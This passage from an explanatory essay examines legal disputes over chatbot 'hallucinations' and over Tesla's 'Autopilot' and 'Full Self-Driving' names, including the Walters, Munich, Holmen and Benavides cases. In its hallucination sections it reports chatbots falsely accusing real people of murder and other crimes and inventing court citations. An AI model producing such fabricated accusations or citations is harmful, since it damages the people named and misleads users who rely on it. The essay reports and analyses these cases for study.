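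Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. DW reports that the judges disagreed because the overview was a complete statement in itself and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the judges also thought treating overviews like search results would leave victims without a remedy, because there is no other author to sue.

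The Munich ruling and *Walters* don't directly contradict each other. The publishers sought an injunction, which a German court can grant without finding Google negligent, while Walters sought damages. Riehl had also received far more specific warnings than someone glancing at a search page. The Munich ruling may not be final, because Google challenged it in June, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

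### The same output as inaccurate personal data

European data protection law lets people complain about a false output without proving defamation. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, found that ChatGPT described him as a man who had murdered two of his children, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false but included real details about him.

The privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of Holmen with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. The group's announcement, *AI hallucinations*, uses the popular word in its title. The formal complaint, noyb (2025), instead describes processing that results in "inaccurate outputs", because it relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to keep personal data accurate.

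This legal category changes what Holmen has to prove and what he asks for. He was the user himself, so in an American defamation suit he would first have to show that somebody else had received the story. Under the GDPR, he doesn't have to show that another reader believed it or that OpenAI was reckless. Rather than seek damages, noyb wants the data protection authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model.

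OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that it was working to "reduce hallucinations" and that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT it had since improved with online search. A general warning that ChatGPT makes mistakes doesn't satisfy noyb either. Its lawyer Joakim Söderberg argues in Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer that it may not be true.

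Söderberg's argument is strong where an output names a private person and accuses him of murder, but the remedy is a harder problem. A language model has no entry for Holmen that an engineer can edit, the way a bank can correct a wrong address in its database. In an earlier complaint from April 2024, noyb asked OpenAI to correct or erase a public figure's wrong date of birth, and the company replied that it couldn't correct the data. The GDPR requires "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, so a regulator would have to decide what is reasonable for a language model. It could require OpenAI to block certain outputs even if retraining the model for each complaint would be excessive.

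No regulator has decided Holmen's case yet. Ireland's data protection authority took the lead in 2025, and noyb still lists the case as pending.

### Invented citations in court

Judges have dealt with hallucinations most often in their own courtrooms. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York on 22 June 2023, two lawyers submitted decisions that ChatGPT had invented and stood by them after the court asked questions. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine. He said that using AI for help is not inherently improper, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

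Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, collects similar decisions in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It had about 712 at the end of December 2025, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill, a legal software company, reports that it had 2,184 by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. The database therefore grew by about five cases a day on average between those dates. Some of the growth may come from better searching, and the database misses any invented citation that no judge noticed.

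Calling an error a "hallucination" has not excused these lawyers, because their duty to check citations doesn't depend on how the mistake arose. UNC Law Library quotes a 2026 change to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer who cites a fake case breaks this rule whether they invented it or copied it from a chatbot.

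If anything, lawyers are worse off because the failure is so well known. In early 2023 it was just about believable that a lawyer had never heard of ChatGPT inventing cases, but after three years of headlines that excuse is much weaker.

### A known failure is both foreseeable and disclosed

The general argument for liability is that a failure common enough to have its own name is foreseeable, so a company that releases a chatbot knowing that it makes false criminal accusations should take precautions, or pay if it doesn't. The opposing argument is that the failure is widely known, so readers who have seen the warnings should check what the chatbot tells them and are responsible for what they do if they don't.

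| Dispute | What decides it | Did warnings or public knowledge help the defendant? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | How a reasonable reader would take the output, fault and damage | Yes | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Publication, actual malice and possibly damage | Not yet decided | Google lost its motion to dismiss in July 2026 |
| Publishers against Google, Munich | Whether Google itself made a false statement | No | Order against Google in May 2026, which it challenged |
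| Holmen's GDPR complaint | Whether the personal data are accurate | Not yet decided | Pending |
| Lawyers with invented citations | Whether the lawyer checked | No | Courts have imposed fines and other sanctions |

Foreseeability alone did not help Walters, because a company can know that its chatbot will make some false statements and still take reasonable care. A claimant needs evidence of a precaution the company should have taken. For instance, a developer could make its chatbot refuse to accuse private individuals of crimes unless it can link to a source. Notice of a specific falsehood, which Starbuck says he gave, is even stronger evidence.

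Disclosure has a different weakness. A warning is fair to users, who can decide whether to rely on an answer, but a person falsely accused in that answer has no such choice. Suppose a manager asks a chatbot about an accountant who has applied for a job, and the answer includes a made-up conviction for embezzlement. The manager ignores the warning and quietly rejects her. The warning may show that the manager was careless, but it doesn't help the accountant.

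For this reason, a warning should not defeat her claim by itself, though it may still matter for other parts of the case. The Volokh Conspiracy has discussed the view that disclaimers "do not defeat liability outright" but could make judges and juries doubt that the output caused any damage. In the accountant's case, the rejection would be good evidence of damage if she ever learned the reason for it.

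Public knowledge of hallucinations tends to move responsibility from the developer to the person who relies on the output. AEI's article on *Walters* supports this result, because a newspaper that prints a chatbot's accusation without checking it would be easier to sue than the chatbot's maker. This is reasonable for journalists and lawyers, whose job includes checking, but less so when companies give customers chatbots and expect them to believe the answers. A tribunal rejected much the same argument when Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger false information about fares.

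### Does "hallucination" make people blame companies less?

None of these rulings depended on the word "hallucination". Judges and regulators asked whether the statement was false, who had made it, what the reader understood and what precautions anyone had taken. But the critics' claim is also about public opinion, and the word could influence jurors or customers even if it has no legal effect.

The experiments by Langer and colleagues and by Candrian and Scherer don't test this claim, because they varied the name of the system, not the name of its failure. Petersen and Almor came closer by calling the chatbot's bad advice an error in only one of their two descriptions, but neither description used "hallucination".

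Researchers could test the effect of these words directly with a simple experiment. They would tell every participant that a chatbot had falsely accused an accountant of embezzlement, and vary only whether it "hallucinated", "confabulated", "fabricated" or "made an error in" the accusation. Participants would then rate how much they blame the company and how much they would trust the chatbot next time. The researchers would need about 390 people per word to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two of the words.

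Calling an error a "hallucination" may help the company by making it sound like something that happened to the chatbot, or hurt the company by reminding people that it knew about the problem and sold the product anyway. Until researchers measure the word's effect, the claim that using it makes companies seem less responsible is a reasonable guess. Lawyers on both sides would be wise to say exactly what the chatbot got wrong.

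## "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

The carmaker Tesla sells a driver-assistance system as "Autopilot" and a more capable one as "Full Self-Driving" (FSD). The stakes are higher than with "hallucination", because a driver who takes these names literally may stop watching the road. Researchers have measured how drivers react to the name "Autopilot", and regulators and a jury have had to judge Tesla's use of it.

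### Driver assistance and automated driving

SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, a car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and take over as soon as something goes wrong. At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions, and the driver only has to take over when it signals. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within its limits. Waymo's taxis fit that description, and were running without drivers in ten cities by February 2026, according to *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (Petrow-Cohen, 2026). A Level 5 car could drive itself in all conditions.

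Autopilot and FSD both need an attentive driver, which puts them at Level 2. To the driver, Level 2 can feel just like automated driving until something goes wrong. A car may steer correctly for 50 miles and then fail to brake for a parked truck. Regulators, safety advocates and some Tesla customers have complained that the product names suggest full autonomy (Claims Journal, *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators*, 2026).

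### What drivers thought was safe with five names

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund, surveyed 2,005 American drivers by telephone. Each driver answered questions about two of five system names, chosen at random (Teoh, 2020), so about 800 drivers responded to each name. All five names belonged to real Level 2 systems, but the interviewers didn't mention the brands or describe what the systems could do, according to eDriving, a driver-safety company.

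The table shows the percentage who thought it safe to do each thing while the system was on, from slides that Teoh (2019), in *Driving Automation Research Program*, presented to a working group in Maryland:

| Behaviour | Autopilot (Tesla) | ProPilot Assist (Nissan) | Super Cruise (Cadillac) | Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) | Traffic Jam Assist (Audi, Acura) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel | 48% | 33% | 27% | 27% | 21% |
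| Feet away from the pedals | 37% | 30% | 37% | 25% | 25% |
| Looking at scenery | 36% | 32% | 29% | 31% | 25% |
| Texting | 16% | 9% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| Taking a nap | 6% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The gap is widest for hands-off driving, where the figure is 48% for "Autopilot" and averages 27% for the other names. With 800 answers per name, chance could easily produce a gap of four or five points, but not one of 15 or more. Very few people thought they could take a nap with any of the systems, so hardly anyone understood "Autopilot" to mean a car that needs no driver.

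People also underestimated Super Cruise. It was the only one of the five systems that didn't warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. Yet only 27% thought hands-off driving was safe with it. The names could therefore lead people to overestimate or underestimate a system, though underestimating it is safer.

The survey probably measured more than the effect of the word "Autopilot". Many respondents must have known that Autopilot was Tesla's system, and some would have heard what Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, had said about it. Few probably had similar associations with Driving Assistant Plus. The label brought other beliefs to mind, as in the survey experiments on "a democracy". IIHS could have reduced this problem by also testing an invented name with a similar meaning, such as "Copilot Drive".

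### Beliefs, owners and actual driving

Most respondents had no experience with the systems, so IIHS also surveyed users. Its *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* compares users of Super Cruise, Autopilot and ProPilot Assist. Super Cruise users were the most likely to say that something they considered unsafe with the system off was safe with it on, and ProPilot Assist users were the least likely.

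Super Cruise users thus ranked above Autopilot users, although that name had not stood out in the telephone survey. IIHS attributes the differences partly to design and marketing. Super Cruise permits hands-off driving, and its television commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. IIHS thinks the names may also have contributed, since "Autopilot" recalls aircraft and "Assist" suggests help for a driver. But the groups differed in other ways too. For example, most Super Cruise and Autopilot owners were men.

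The two surveys are good evidence that names affect what people believe about a system they don't know, but weak evidence about crashes, because neither observed anyone driving. A person who tells an interviewer that hands-off driving is safe may still hold the wheel because the car sounds an alarm otherwise. Another may correctly say that it is unsafe, but start reading messages at 70 mph after three months without an incident.

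Teoh writes that a name can't teach drivers how to use a system, but thinks it should at least not mislead them. Teoh's slides summarise another IIHS experiment, in which people often failed to notice from the car's display that its cruise control hadn't detected a vehicle ahead. Training helped them recognise when the steering assistance had temporarily stopped working.

### Tesla's case for the names

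Defenders of the name "Autopilot" compare the system with aircraft autopilots. *German Court Overrules “Tesla Autopilot” Marketing Ban* (2022), published by CleanTechnica, a website sympathetic to Tesla, points out that an aircraft's autopilot doesn't let the pilots sleep or watch a film. By that standard, "Autopilot" is a fair name for a Level 2 system, which also does much of the work while a human keeps watch.

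The comparison to aircraft autopilot is accurate, but it only helps people who know how pilots work. Pilots are professionally trained to know exactly when to intervene. A car buyer may know the word mainly from the expression "on autopilot", which means doing something without paying attention.

Tesla's argument about warnings is stronger. In a court filing that Petrow-Cohen quotes, the company wrote that nobody could buy or use either system without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous". *Tesla's Autopilot Found Most Likely to Confuse Drivers on Safety* (Lahucik, 2019) reports that even the president of IIHS conceded that Tesla's manual clearly describes Autopilot's steering as a "hands-on feature". The telephone survey gave people the name without the manual or the messages on the car's screen, so it probably overstates how many Tesla owners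 are confused.

But Tesla's own evidence suggests that the warnings didn't reach everyone. The company hired a polling expert for a dispute with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and the poll showed that the names had at least partly confused roughly a third of buyers, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*, an article highly critical of Tesla. Tesla says it has 1.1 million FSD subscribers. If a third of them were confused, that would be about 370,000 drivers. Many might be wrong only about details, but even a few seriously mistaken drivers can cause harm on public roads.

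"Full Self-Driving" is harder to defend by analogy, because no familiar machine has that name and needs constant supervision. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), Tesla argued instead that "capability" in the product's original name, "Full Self-Driving Capability", meant that software updates would one day enable the cars to drive themselves. The word can be read that way, but a driver deciding whether to watch the road needs to know what the car can do today.

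### Germany and California object

Germany's vehicle authority wrote to Tesla in October 2016 demanding that the company stop using the "misleading term" Autopilot in advertising, according to Fortune (2016). A competition watchdog later won a ruling in Munich that the word, together with other parts of Tesla's advertising, could make consumers think the cars were "technically able to drive completely autonomously", as *German court calls Tesla Autopilot claims misleading* reports. Another court overturned the resulting ban in 2022.

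California passed a law in 2022 against misleading names for driver assistance, but the name "Full Self-Driving" did not disappear from the state, as Bishop (2022) had concluded it would in *Tesla can no longer use the term “FSD” (Full Self-Driving) in California*. Tesla eventually changed its names because of a dispute over marketing that began in May 2021, before the law existed.

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, accused Tesla of false advertising. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a sentence on Tesla's website describing a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative law judge held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and decided against Tesla. The DMV adopted the judge's findings on 16 December (California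 DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

The judge found "Full Self-Driving" simply false, but said "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026).

Yet Tesla had to give up "Autopilot", the ambiguous name, but could keep most of "Full Self-Driving Capability", the false one. It had already changed the latter to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the DMV accepted that this made clear that drivers must supervise the system. For "Autopilot", the DMV gave Tesla 60 days to act or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. The judge had also wanted to suspend Tesla's manufacturing licence for 30 days, but the DMV permanently waived that penalty.

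Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that the company had also removed the term from its California marketing. Around the same time, Tesla ended the $8,000 one-time purchase option for FSD, leaving only the $99 monthly subscription. New customers therefore pay for what the system does now rather than for promised future software.

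The California case differs from most other naming disputes over AI because the name was part of the legal test. Judge Lin could ignore whether Workday called its software a tool, because the issue under discrimination law is who made the decision. In false-advertising law, the test is whether the system can do what the company's words lead people to believe it can. If Tesla had sold the same car and software as "Driver Assist", the DMV would have had no case about the name, though it could still have objected to the sentence about "no action required".

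In a complaint against the DMV dated 13 February 2026, Tesla seeks to overturn the decision and regain the right to use both names. The company argues that the agency never proved that anyone was confused. According to KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026), the DMV called no consumer witnesses and, in Tesla's words, "relied almost entirely on the testimony of a single law professor". This is a fair criticism of the agency's preparation, since a good survey of Tesla owners would have been better evidence than a professor's opinion. But the poll that Tesla commissioned provides some of the missing evidence, and its results go against the company.

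Tesla also complains that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. That would be a good reason not to impose a heavy fine for past use. But the DMV's order ultimately dealt only with whether Tesla could keep using the names, and the DMV's earlier knowledge is a poor reason to allow that.

### "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe

In October 2026, while seeking EU-wide approval for FSD, Tesla renamed it "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. Germany's transport ministry had called the old name misleading even with "Supervised" attached, because the system doesn't do all of the driving. California's DMV had accepted the name with that qualifier, or at least decided not to punish it, two years after Tesla introduced the qualifier.

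*Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the renaming as part of a deal. Tesla offered the new name in September talks with Germany's transport minister. The two sides also agreed that the system could exceed the speed limit by up to 10%, whereas the version Dutch regulators approved in April reportedly allowed up to 50%. In return, Germany would support EU-wide approval.

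The speed rule changes how the car drives, but the new name is a small concession for Tesla. Lambert found that the German sales page was otherwise a translation of the American one. Tesla still told customers that the car would drive them "almost anywhere" under their supervision, and ended the page with a section headed "The future is autonomous". A customer who reads the whole page may get much the same impression as before, but someone who hears only the name will probably expect less of the system. The American page still offers "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

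### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. If the $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's 33% share, total losses came to about $129 million.

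In his closing argument, the plaintiffs' lawyer Brett Schreiber told the jury that Tesla's decision even to use the word "Autopilot" showed it was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Jurors also heard Musk's public statements about the system. Tesla objected to this after the trial, but Judge Beth Bloom rejected the objection, Electrek (2026) reports.

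A misleading name can help explain the crash in such a case if it made the driver trust the car too much. It can also support punishment if it suggests that the company knowingly misled drivers. Schreiber mostly made the second argument, and punitive damages make up about 82% of what Tesla owes. The name may therefore have cost Tesla more as evidence of its attitude than as a cause of the crash, though only the jurors know how they reached their figures.

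McGee's conduct is Tesla's best defence. No warning or manual permitted him to search the floor for a phone at 62 mph, and a driver can do the same with ordinary cruise control. The jury seems to have largely agreed, since it held McGee mainly responsible. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), from a group that supports the company's appeal, argues that a $200 million punishment makes no legal sense when somebody else was primarily at fault and Tesla did nothing reprehensible.

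McGee's two-thirds share of the fault is a good reason for him to bear most of the compensation, but punitive damages depend on how badly a company behaved. A carmaker that knowingly encouraged many drivers to be careless could deserve a severe penalty even if each driver was also to blame. The disagreement is over whether Tesla did that, and its repeated warnings are strong evidence that it didn't intend anyone to look away from the road.

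Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July, the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counts only the compensation Tesla owes, the limit on punitive damages would be about $128 million, and the total would fall from $243 million to $170 million.

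The appeal still appears to be undecided. Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the Miami trial but settled at least four other Autopilot suits in the six months after it, so other cases may never produce a ruling. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported another settlement in September.

### The name, the advertising, Musk and the car

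Nobody can tell how much of Tesla's 33% share of the fault is due to the name, because the jury considered the word "Autopilot" along with Musk's statements and the car's design. Design was evidently important, because the business groups supporting Tesla's appeal object to what they see as a new duty to fit cars with non-standard features, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's (2026) summary of their brief. That dispute would be the same if the system had always been called "Tesla Assisted Driving".

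A lawsuit by California buyers shows why lawyers might prefer to rely on a name rather than other advertising. The buyers say Tesla misled them by claiming on its website that cars sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. A federal judge allowed thousands of them to sue as a class. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in October 2026 because the buyers couldn't show that all of them had seen the claim, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the claim was false, and the buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, as Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports.

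Everyone who pays for "Full Self-Driving", by contrast, has seen the name, so a claim based on the name alone would avoid the question of which buyers saw which statements. But if Tesla is right that every buyer also saw the warnings, the buyers would have to prove that the name misled people despite those warnings.

Regulators also have concerns about FSD that are unrelated to its name. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, told Tesla that its social media posts exaggerated what FSD could do, according to Digital Trends. In October 2025 the agency also opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas after linking FSD to 58 incidents, focusing on cars that ran red lights or drove into oncoming lanes. A better name might make drivers quicker to intervene in these situations, but it wouldn't change how the software drives.

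The European renaming could offer a rare chance to measure how a name affects driving, because Tesla changed the name but kept most of the sales pitch. Researchers could compare drivers in a country such as the Netherlands before and after October 2026. This would be more reliable than a comparison with American drivers, because European regulators have approved a more restricted version of the system. The researchers would need to use only the months before Tesla changes the speed settings. They would also need to look separately at people who subscribed after the renaming, because those who already knew the system as "Full Self-Driving" may still think of it that way.
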